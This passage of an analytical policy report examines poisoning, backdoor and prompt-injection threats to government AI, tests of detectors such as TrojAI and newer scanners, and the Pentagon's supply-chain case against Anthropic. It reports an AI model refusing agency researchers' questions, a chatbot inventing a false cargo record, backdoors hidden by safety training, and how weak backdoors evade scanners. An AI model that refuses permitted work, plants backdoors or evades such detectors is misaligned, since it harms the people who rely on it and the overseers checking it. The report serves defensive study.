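None of the accounts suggests that an enemy was involved, but an attack could have produced the same events. If Iranian intelligence had planted a false cargo record on a website that the chatbot searched, the analyst would have received a similarly confident answer and sent out a similar report. Iran would also have had a motive, since a clash between the United States and China could have drawn American forces away from the war.

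To tell the two apart, investigators would need a record of what the chatbot read. If one of the documents contained the false description of the cargo, they could ask who wrote it and why. If none did, the chatbot probably made it up. If an analyst had pasted the material into a commercial chatbot, the agency might have no such record.

Accidental errors are also likely to be far more common than attacks. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency finds 200 serious AI errors in a year and that an enemy caused one of them. A test that recognises 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of accidental errors would flag about 11 cases, of which about ten would be accidental. An agency that treated every flagged case as sabotage would make many false accusations, perhaps during a war.

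The opposite mistake, deleting a planted lie as just another chatbot invention, is equally easy.

### American accusations of copying

The US government's accusations that China is attacking American AI are mostly about copying. In April 2026 a White House memo accused organisations based mainly in China of running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a more capable one. China's embassy called the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

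Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports one argument about reliability from Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser. He said that copying a model can strip out the safeguards meant to keep its answers neutral and truthful. That could make the copy less trustworthy, but it doesn't change the American original.

A much longer accusation followed in a joint advisory, which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, dates to 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies describe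 resellers who hide where requests come from, and pools of premium accounts that teams of developers share.

The agencies say this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying Beijing ordered it. They also publish little of their evidence, and some details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but both releases still fall after the period they give for the copying.

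These problems don't undermine the general charge, because American developers have reported the same thing. Mahmood cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its models. But distillation copies a model's abilities without changing the model, so it is closer to a breach of confidentiality than of integrity.

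One detail in the advisory resembles an integrity attack. The agencies say MiniMax, another of the six companies, used prompt injections to try to make Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, believe it was a MiniMax product. MiniMax was using the tool for its own programming, so there is no sign that anyone else received altered answers.

### Altered answers for suspected copiers

The three agencies also advise American developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the copier gains less from it. This countermeasure looks more like an integrity attack than anything the agencies accuse China of. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the options, which differ in how much they damage the answers.

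| Measure | Who it is for | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the style or the reasoning, or show less reasoning | Suspected copiers | Still correct, but less useful for training |
| Send requests to a weaker model without saying so | Suspected copiers | Probably more mistakes |
| Alter answers without saying so | Confirmed copiers | Could include false information |

The first measure limits what the developer gives away, and the user still gets a correct answer. The second is a mild form of general degradation, because the user gets worse results while believing the service is working normally. The third would be data poisoning if a developer used it to give false answers and the copier trained on them. Mahmood lists "output perturbation, data poisoning, and information throttling" among the strategies that AI companies use against copiers.

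The recommendation is therefore a government-endorsed integrity measure, at least in its stronger forms. It differs from an ordinary attack because the developer changes only what its own service sends out, and the copier has broken the terms of use and chosen to train on the answers. The agencies say the aim is to reduce the value of copying. They don't tell developers to plant errors on military subjects or include a backdoor.

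Mahmood writes that in April 2026 Iran attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI built on stolen American technology. If that is right, false answers from an American chatbot could still reach a foreign army's equipment through a Chinese model. The chatbot's developer would have little idea which errors had survived training or who would run the finished model. There is no evidence that false answers have spread this way, and the agencies say copiers already run quality checks to detect altered answers.

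Innocent customers are at risk too. Help Net Security's list of warning signs includes round-the-clock activity and new subscriptions that quickly reach maximum usage. A government contractor that leaves AI agents running overnight could look similar. If a developer wrongly suspected the contractor and sent the contractor's requests to a weaker model, the contractor would get less reliable answers and no warning. Mahmood notes that companies worry about affecting permitted use.

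The advisory also complicates any future American complaint about poisoned AI. A Chinese developer that found false answers in its training data could point to written advice from three US agencies. But the developer couldn't easily tell whether an American company had altered the answers on purpose or the company's model had made a mistake.

### Charges of sabotage from Washington and Beijing

Mahmood makes the more serious accusation. The paper's title and opening pages describe a Chinese campaign to steal and sabotage American AI as already under way. In the chapter on sabotage, Mahmood writes more cautiously that China "may soon" exploit the weaknesses of AI systems to slow American development.

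Some of the evidence for theft is solid. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google. As evidence of sabotage, Mahmood notes that China made DeepSeek researchers hand in their passports, which may help China keep its talent but does not affect American models. The paper's only case of poisoning is a claim by Pliny, a Western researcher, to have affected a Chinese model. The paper otherwise argues from experiments, including the 250-document study, about what a well-resourced team of Chinese operatives could do.

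Mahmood concludes that Americans "must assume" Chinese operatives will attempt sophisticated poisoning, and that the available evidence suggests they will succeed. It may be prudent for developers to assume an attempt, since they can't wait for proof before protecting their data. But the claim that China will try rests only on motive and feasibility, and the prediction of success goes beyond what experiments on fairly small models have shown.

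China's government has published a similar warning about its own AI. On 21 April 2026 the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, posted an article about "AI poisoning" on the social network WeChat. *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*, from the Taiwanese news site udn, describes the post in detail. The ministry describes data poisoning as a way to weaken a model's performance and accuracy. It says businesses often use the method against competitors and that espionage may sometimes be involved.

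Most of the ministry's examples are commercial. It describes sellers who flood the web with invented product descriptions and fake reviews for AI models to pick up. It also warns that criminals can fine-tune a model or tamper with a plug-in to add backdoors triggered by certain keywords or types of product. It considers this a direct threat to AI in government, medicine and finance, and says poisoned data could distort the statistics officials use to make decisions.

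The ministry mentions foreign governments only as a possible threat. It says that outside forces could easily exploit the trade in poisoned data and that hostile ones may use it to spread political rumours. It doesn't name a state, an affected system or an incident. It also counts attacks on the Communist Party's reputation as political harm, so it might treat accurate criticism of the party as poisoning. The article is good evidence that Chinese security officials take the danger seriously, but it offers hardly any that such an attack has taken place.

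### How much the lack of confirmed cases shows

The lack of a confirmed case would mean more if the public could expect to hear about one. Suppose that, before looking at the record, an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that some state has degraded another government's AI. Let d be the chance that such an attack would have become public by now. If there has been no confirmed report, the analyst's estimate should fall to:

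0.5 × (1 − d) ÷ (0.5 × (1 − d) + 0.5)

The estimate depends heavily on d. From an arbitrary starting figure of 50%, it drops to about 17% if d is 80%, but only to about 47% if d is 10%.

The value of d is probably low. Fast16 went about two decades without a public analysis. Aircraft took off because of the false report about the Chinese ship, yet the public learned about it months later and only because anonymous officials talked to CNN. The Maritime Executive says there are no standard guidelines across the US military for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Without an agreed way to catch errors, agencies are unlikely to keep a complete record of them, and a pattern that pointed to an attack could go unnoticed.

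Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. A developer that admits that its model was poisoned may lose customers. Mahmood cites press reports that AI companies have discouraged their security staff from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses, and that some have used very restrictive confidentiality agreements. An intelligence agency that learned about the poisoning from a spy in the rival's service could expose the spy by announcing it.

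The difficulty of attribution makes public confirmation even less likely. An agency first has to notice a wrong answer and rule out an ordinary error. It then has to find the material that caused the wrong answer, show that somebody planted it, and connect that person to a government. Even then, it may not know whether the government meant to affect this particular system. French investigators traced the Pravda network to a company in occupied Crimea, but its owners' plans for AI remain uncertain. When the false material entered through training data, the search may stop much earlier, because the finished model contains no record of which page contributed what.

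Still, the absence of a public case is some evidence against a large sabotage campaign that American officials knew about. Mahmood wanted to show that China sabotages American AI and would surely have used a real case if one had been public. The three US agencies were willing to accuse six Chinese companies by name and list the models those companies had copied, so such a campaign would probably have leaked or appeared in a similar document. A small operation that nobody noticed would not have changed the public record.

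Some web pages claim that named state hacking groups have poisoned AI models, but don't link to a statement from the victim, an indictment or a technical report. Naming a real group makes these stories sound well researched, so it helps to check what the group's known victims have reported. For instance, OpenAI has said that a Chinese group called SweetSpecter has tried to get into the company with personalised phishing emails, as Mahmood notes. This is evidence of an attempted break-in, but not of altered data or models.

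## How well the defences work when tested

Defenders can poison a model themselves to see which defences catch it, without waiting for a confirmed attack. For an attack on the intelligence-summary tool, the check on the model file would be an early defence and the analyst who reads the summary would be the last.

### Signed model files

To sign a model, a developer computes the file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and uses a secret key to produce a signature from it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This is safer than publishing the hash alone, because an attacker who replaces a file on a download site can often replace the hash listed beside it, but can't produce the developer's signature for the new file without the secret key.

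Stored models need this protection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the closing account of a US intelligence programme on backdoors, describes how researchers at the security company Wiz got into the AI platform of the software company SAP and reached customers' private files. Wiz found similar weaknesses at Hugging Face, a popular library of downloadable models. An intruder with that access might have been able to alter a model, but an agency that checked the developer's signature would have rejected the altered file.

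A valid signature proves only that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file. If somebody poisoned the training data, the developer will sign the poisoned model in good faith. Attackers can also sign a doctored copy of a popular model and, as Reese and colleagues warn, upload it under a similar name, so the agency has to check whose signature it is.

Agencies also often change a model before using it. A contractor may compress it or fine-tune it on the agency's reports, and either step changes the file's hash. Each organisation that changes the file therefore has to sign its own version and record which version it started from. Banerjee and Aarne want similar records for training data. If somebody discovers that a page is false, the developer can use these records to look up which models were trained on it, but the records don't help anyone discover that the page is false.

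### Screening the data

Developers filter training data to remove spam, gibberish and duplicates, and these filters might remove poisoned documents too. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports detection rates, though for prompts rather than training documents. The researchers planted backdoors in models that handle both text and images, then ran several security scanners on prompts containing the triggers, with 100 prompts for each combination of scanner and trigger. A scanner for gibberish flagged 70% of the prompts whose trigger consisted of lookalike characters. No scanner caught more than a tiny share of the triggers made of ordinary words. Two scanners designed to find prompt injections caught almost nothing, because a trigger doesn't look like an instruction.

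Training data is harder to screen than prompts because poisoned documents can be so rare, and some published poisoning methods survive screening.

An imperfect filter can still help. If an attacker published 250 documents and a filter removed 70% of them, 75 would remain, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiment by Anthropic and its British partners. But the attacker could publish about 830 documents, so that about 250 got through.

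False alarms matter less for this filter than for most other defences. If it had also discarded 5% of the clean text, the largest model in that experiment would have lost 13 billion of its 260 billion tokens, and nobody would have had to read the discarded pages. The loss would be more serious for an obscure subject, because the filter might remove one of the few accurate pages.

Each of the three kinds of attack poses a different problem for a filter. An attacker may need millions of documents to lower a model's overall quality, and that many documents are likely to contain repetition that a filter can detect. A false report about a submarine fleet can be well written and appear only a few times. A filter can detect gibberish without any information about submarines, but it would need the true number to detect a false one. Hershkovitz says more generally that screening tools have difficulty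 detecting poisoned samples that look valid.

### TrojAI's tests of finished models

If poisoned data gets through the filters, the agency can still inspect the finished model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether software could recognise a backdoored model without seeing its training data. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor.

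NIST, the US standards institute, and its partners trained collections of clean and backdoored models and gave research teams some labelled ones to practise on. NIST then ran the teams' detection programs, without internet access or human help, on models the teams had never seen. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might gradually tune a program to the hidden test. NIST kept a further set of models in reserve to check for this. It also released fewer practice models over the years, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored.

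Most teams settled on one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to find an input or output that a backdoor would explain. It takes much more computing power, and Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method in the programme's contests.

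NIST's main measure was a score called the area under the curve (AUC). If we pick one backdoored model and one clean model at random, the AUC is the probability that the detector rates the backdoored one as more suspicious. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. These are the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in several rounds:

| Round | What the models did | AUC |
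|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 0.91 |
| May 2021 | Found names in text | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Found objects in images | 0.96 |
| February 2024 | Recognised hostile network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generated text | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is the most relevant to the agency's summary tool. One of the two teams that achieved it this way, led from Purdue University, used a method called BAIT. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger tends to complete that sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word, and looks for a sentence that the model completes with unusual confidence after many unrelated prompts. In the team's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older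 methods the team had adapted to the task.

### Why the perfect score is misleading

The language-model round favoured detectors in several ways. NIST preferred to train models from scratch, because that makes them differ from one another and makes backdoors harder to find. This would have cost too much for language models, so NIST fine-tuned a public model instead. A detector could therefore look for oddities in the difference between the public model and the fine-tuned one. BAIT also relies on the backdoor having a fixed target sentence. A backdoor that made the summary tool understate any submarine count it found would have no such sentence.

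NIST's backdoors were also unusually reliable. Each one had to work more than 95% of the time to enter the language-model round. Researchers later took the best detectors from four teams, all of which had scored 1.00 in the original test, and ran them on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. Still, the language-model result matters because a spy service may be satisfied with a backdoor that works occasionally, like the one that made an AI agent run a malicious command in about 8% of tries.

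An AUC also measures only how well a detector ranks models against each other, but an agency that has bought one model needs to know whether that model's score is too high. Early in the programme, many detectors ranked models well but gave poor estimates of the probability that a given model had a backdoor. NIST responded by making AUC the main measure. That was fair to the researchers, but the poor estimates would still be a problem for a buyer.

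False alarms persisted throughout the programme, partly because clean models can develop something like a backdoor by accident. If most photographs of cows in the training data show grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". An attacker can exploit one without having planted it, so an agency should want to know about it. But finding one isn't evidence of sabotage, and an agency that treated it as such might accuse an innocent supplier.

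Defenders who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it. In TrojAI's later rounds, NIST scored repair methods on how much they weakened the backdoor and how well they preserved the model's normal abilities. Some methods scored well, but Reese and colleagues say defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They also describe an Anthropic experiment in which further safety training failed to remove backdoors. Training on deliberately difficult prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the unwanted behaviour. For an important system, replacing the model with a clean backup, if one exists, is safer than repairing it.

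Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the gaps in TrojAI's work. Governments are now adopting these kinds of systems.

### Newer scanners for language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that requires no prior information about what a backdoor does. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner first prompts the model in a way that makes it reproduce fragments of its training data. It then searches those fragments for possible trigger phrases and tests each one for several signs that it is real. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next word. It also makes the output much more predictable. Incomplete versions of a trigger often work too,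 so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models can't establish a very low false-alarm rate. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of all clean models, it would pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time:

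0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055

The scanner did less well on backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output differs each time. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models with this kind of backdoor. Microsoft acknowledges this weakness and recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so an agency can't use it on a commercial model that it reaches only over the internet.

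*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoor that responds to a subject instead of a phrase would show up in a model's outputs. The researchers sampled 512 short outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one had anything to do with it. They tested the scanner's premise but not the complete scanner, and longer or more numerous samples might have revealed more. The relevant output did stand out when the researchers scored all 512 by comparison with a second model. But an agency relying on leaked training examples could easily miss a backdoor of this kind, such as one about a class of submarine.

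Some detectors also mistake an unfamiliar training method for a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that measures how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the highest score among a group of clean models, and every backdoored model scored above it. They then tried it on six clean models, some trained more slowly than usual, and it wrongly flagged two. After they adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the test.

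That correction worked because the researchers knew what had gone wrong, but an agency checking a foreign model may not know how the developer trained it. The detector's margin also shrank on other families of models, and for one family the threshold depended on a single clean model. Reese and colleagues found that TrojAI's detectors were also very sensitive to changes in training settings.

### Tests on military systems

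An attacker can also use false inputs to fool a model that hasn't been tampered with, and scanning the model's weights would not reveal this. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) worked on this problem in a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Its researchers released free tools for testing defences, including Armory, software for running many attacks against a defence under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes. Developers can use these tools to compare defences, but a good result on photographs doesn't show how a drone would perform in battle.

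DARPA says that researchers usually test attacks in much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. It concludes that the risks to military AI in the field "remain largely unknown". Its newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to assess those risks.

SABER is building a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, based on an interview with the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, sets out a plan of about two years. After four months of preparation, the team would spend nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles in four exercises, then repeat the process with drones. Bastian said earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. SABER's attackers may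 also target the vehicle's sensors, data links or surroundings.

The approach of DARPA's SABER programme is a better test of reliability than scanning a model, because the attackers can combine methods and the defenders can measure whether the vehicle still completes its task. SABER doesn't appear to have published any results yet. That fits its timetable, since Kitware (2026), one of its contractors, announced its two-year, $4 million contract, which includes field tests, only in May. DARPA may keep the most useful findings secret, because a rival could learn from them which attacks work.

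### Monitoring a system in use

Once an agency is using a model, it can check the inputs for triggers. Reese and colleagues describe an early method for image recognition that blends each incoming picture with several others. If the picture is ordinary, the program's answers vary from blend to blend, but if it contains a trigger, the program tends to keep giving the attacker's answer. The method works only if the trigger is strong enough to override everything else in the picture.

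*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector for a newer kind of language model, which fills in a passage gradually instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers set the detector to raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless prompts. On models without a backdoor, the measured rates ranged from 5.2% to 7.6%. An agency that sends 10,000 harmless prompts a day would get 520 to 760 false alarms. Staff couldn't investigate them all, but the software could send the flagged prompts to a different model.

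Defenders can also monitor the model's internal calculations with a probe, a simple statistical test that researchers train on examples of normal and triggered behaviour. In TrojAI's language models, probes reached an average AUC of 0.998 when the attacker's sentence had come immediately after the trigger in training. The average fell to 0.865 when the sentence could come anywhere after the trigger. The researchers trained each probe for a backdoor they already knew about, which a real defender can't do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work in which probes scored above 0.99 without examples of the hidden trigger, though again on models that researchers had built for the purpose.

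Detectors that look for triggers won't find errors that occur without one. To find those errors, an agency has to measure the system's accuracy. A general decline is easy to detect this way, but detecting a narrow one can take thousands of checked cases.

### Comparing two systems

A second system can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 10% of questions. If an attacker then raises the first model's error rate to 50% on one subject, they will disagree on about half the questions on that subject. An agency that groups disagreements by subject should notice the increase.

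Resolving the disagreements still takes work. If ten out of 1,000 questions concern the affected subject, staff will have about 100 disagreements to check, of which only about five will be on that subject. But that is far less work than checking all 1,000 answers, and the false answers are almost certain to be among those 100. The comparison also works on a backdoor, provided that the second model doesn't share it, because the trigger will change only the first model's answer.

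All of this depends on the models making different mistakes. Two companies that collect the same web pages may train their models on the same false claim, and the models will then agree on it. The models may also find the same page through search. A user who compared several of the chatbots in NewsGuard's first test could have received false confirmation of a Pravda claim. A model trained on another model's answers can also inherit its flaws, as the smaller model in CrowdStrike's test seems to have done.

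The second system should therefore get its information from a different source. For the ship count, this source could be radar or a person with the original photographs. For a written summary, giving two models the same retrieved documents tests the models but not the documents. An agency could give the second model separate sources, but honest sources often disagree, so this would produce more false alarms.

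TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, presumably because the teams' methods failed on different models. The advantage was less consistent on the models NIST had held in reserve.

### Whether people notice

An analyst's judgement is often the last defence, and the one with the least direct evidence that it works. One TrojAI experiment tested human judgement, though on a different task. A team used image-generating AI to turn reconstructed triggers into clearer pictures, and a competition asked 100 people to identify each one from eight options. For the 12 triggers whose results Reese and colleagues list, an average of about 45% of people chose correctly. The share ranged from 92% for a clownfish to 3% for an apple, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing. An analyst who receives a detector's evidence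 may therefore be unable to interpret it, or may misinterpret it.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Psychologists have observed it in professional pilots using flight simulators. A pilot can at least compare a false warning with the other instruments, but an analyst reading a language model's summary about a secret weapons programme may have nothing to check a plausible false sentence against. The problem could therefore be worse in intelligence work, unless analysts' low expectations of language models make them more careful.

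Hershkovitz recommends exercises that test how analysts and decision-makers behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable. He lists these simulations and methods for managing analysts' confidence in a degraded system as gaps in current research. An agency could run a simple version by planting known errors in some of its own summaries and counting how many its analysts catch before the summaries go out. It would also have to count how often they reject correct statements, because an analyst who rejected every statement would catch every planted error.

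Until agencies do this, the most that can be said is that people have a better chance against repeated errors. Suppose that analysts open the original source behind one claim in 20, chosen at random. A false claim that appears once has a 5% chance of being checked. If it appears in 30 summaries, the chance that somebody checks it at least once is about 79%:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

If an attacker uses a backdoor only once, in a crisis, analysts have only one chance to catch it, and they will probably be in a hurry. Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship only after aircraft were in the air.

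| Defence | General degradation | Targeted degradation | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed files | Catches changes made after signing | Catches changes made after signing | Catches changes made after signing |
| Data screening | Promising, because the attack needs so much text | Weak when false claims look normal | Patchy; almost useless against triggers made of ordinary words |
| Scanning the finished model | Unnecessary, since ordinary accuracy tests work | Little tested | Good for reliable backdoors with fixed outputs; poor for some weaker ones |
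| Military red-team exercises | No public results from SABER | No public results from SABER | No public results from SABER |
| Monitoring in use | Good, through routine accuracy checks | Poor unless staff check the right subject | Promising in laboratories, but with many false alarms |
| Second system | Good | Good if it uses different sources | Good if it doesn't share the backdoor, but only once the trigger appears |
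| Human review | Probably good | Uncertain; better for repeated errors | Uncertain, and only once the trigger appears |

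## How governments and militaries plan for corrupted AI

Governments and militaries can plan to prevent corruption of their AI systems, to detect it, or to keep working when staff no longer trust a system. Officials have written most about prevention, through rules on data and suppliers, and least about working without trustworthy AI, although tests of defences suggest that some corruption will get through.

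### American guidance and law

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published joint guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade site for government contractors, it advises federal agencies, infrastructure operators and companies to check the provenance of data as they collect it and to run quality controls. An agency that buys a finished model doesn't handle the training data, so the guidance suggests having the developer certify that the data contained nothing known to be compromised. The guidance is voluntary, and a developer who hasn't noticed poisoned data could still certify it in good faith.

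CISA and its Australian counterpart led separate guidance in December 2025 on AI in industrial control systems, which run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. This guidance focuses more on what happens after a failure, and operators can follow it without first proving sabotage. The agencies say people should stay responsible for safety decisions, and that language models almost certainly should not make them. They also tell operators to build in safe fallbacks for when the AI fails, and warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run a plant by hand.

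The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 made planning for AI security a legal requirement for the Pentagon. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security that covers model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. Section 1513 requires a security framework for contractors that must address risks including data poisoning, insider threats, tampering and theft. Congress left the standards to the department, so the protection depends on what the framework requires contractors to prove.

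The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "secure-by-design, robust and resilient" AI in national security. The plan is a list of recommended policies that agencies still have to turn into rules, although ExecutiveGov describes this one as a mandate. The plan also proposes an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where developers and agencies could exchange warnings. Banerjee and Aarne also want warnings to be shared. Developers collect many of the same web pages, so if one company finds a planted page and warns the others, they could avoid training on it.

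Almost a year later, the government had apparently not set up the centre. In *Red Lines*, a June report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) was still urging CISA to establish it. Remler also found that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after the models came out. He wants an assessment within 72 hours of each release, and a classified testing programme at the Department of Energy. Faster results would help an agency that is about to download a model. Three days is long enough for standard tests, but probably not for finding a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

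### The supply-chain-risk statute

In 2010 Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers, so it passed what is now 10 U.S.C. 3252. The law lets the secretary of defence exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary could sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it, in order to spy on it or to disrupt or degrade its operation.

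This definition fits integrity attacks well. A backdoor is an unwanted function, and an attack that makes a summarising tool miscount submarines degrades its operation. The adversary doesn't have to be the supplier, so the wording seems to cover a foreign spy service breaking into an honest company's network.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains what the secretary must do before excluding anyone. He must consult procurement officials, then determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also give congressional committees his reasons. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. These checks replace the hearing a contractor would normally get, presumably because Congress expected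 most hostile suppliers to be foreign.

The law is useful when the department suspects a particular supplier, but it helps little when a trusted developer has unknowingly trained a model on a planted web page, because nobody yet has a reason to exclude that developer.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon used section 3252 against Anthropic, an American company whose Claude models it had been using since 2024. The contract dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation. Hegseth also said that no military contractor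 could do any business with the company.

Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, made the technical case in a four-page memo. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors and "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic responded with evidence about how the department runs the models.

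| The Pentagon's concern | Anthropic's answer | What is left of the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during an operation | It can't reach a model once the department has deployed it, or see the prompts | Very little; the government stopped relying on this claim |
| Claude could drift | A deployed model doesn't change, and a newly trained model has to replace it | The replacement might behave differently |
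| Anthropic could poison a new version | The department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it | A hidden backdoor could pass those tests |

The last concern is serious. In its evidence, Anthropic describes tests that give a model realistic prompts and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. These tests would miss a backdoor if the prompts didn't include its trigger. But they would also miss one in any other company's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI.

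The government said the department couldn't trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, because the company had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic said that its restrictions were purely contractual, that it had no objection to the operation, and that it had offered to help the department move to another supplier. It believed the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

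In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon on broader grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, but it is weaker as an argument about sabotage, because a company that openly refuses a use has told its customer what to expect.

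### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not public disagreements over contract terms. She also wrote that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update unnoticed, so that possibility wasn't unique to Anthropic.

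Lin also found serious faults in the procedure. The record in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not show that the department had considered less intrusive measures, and Michael had written the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence. The government's conduct also cast doubt on its stated fear. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security. The day after it, Michael wrote in an email about the contract to the company's chief executive that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process.

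The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), according to Anthropic's (2026) brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The main difference in wording, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, is that section 3252 is about what an "adversary" may do, whereas FASCSA covers "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

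The majority therefore didn't require malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and on the department's fear that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate in action. They thought this fear was reasonable. The dissenting judge read FASCSA as requiring malicious intent, as the other law does.

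Both courts saw evidence about refusals but drew different conclusions. Lin noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the appeals court gave weight to the refusals, even though Anthropic had resolved them, and to the company's theoretical ability to push updates. The law firm criticizes the ruling and asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk too.

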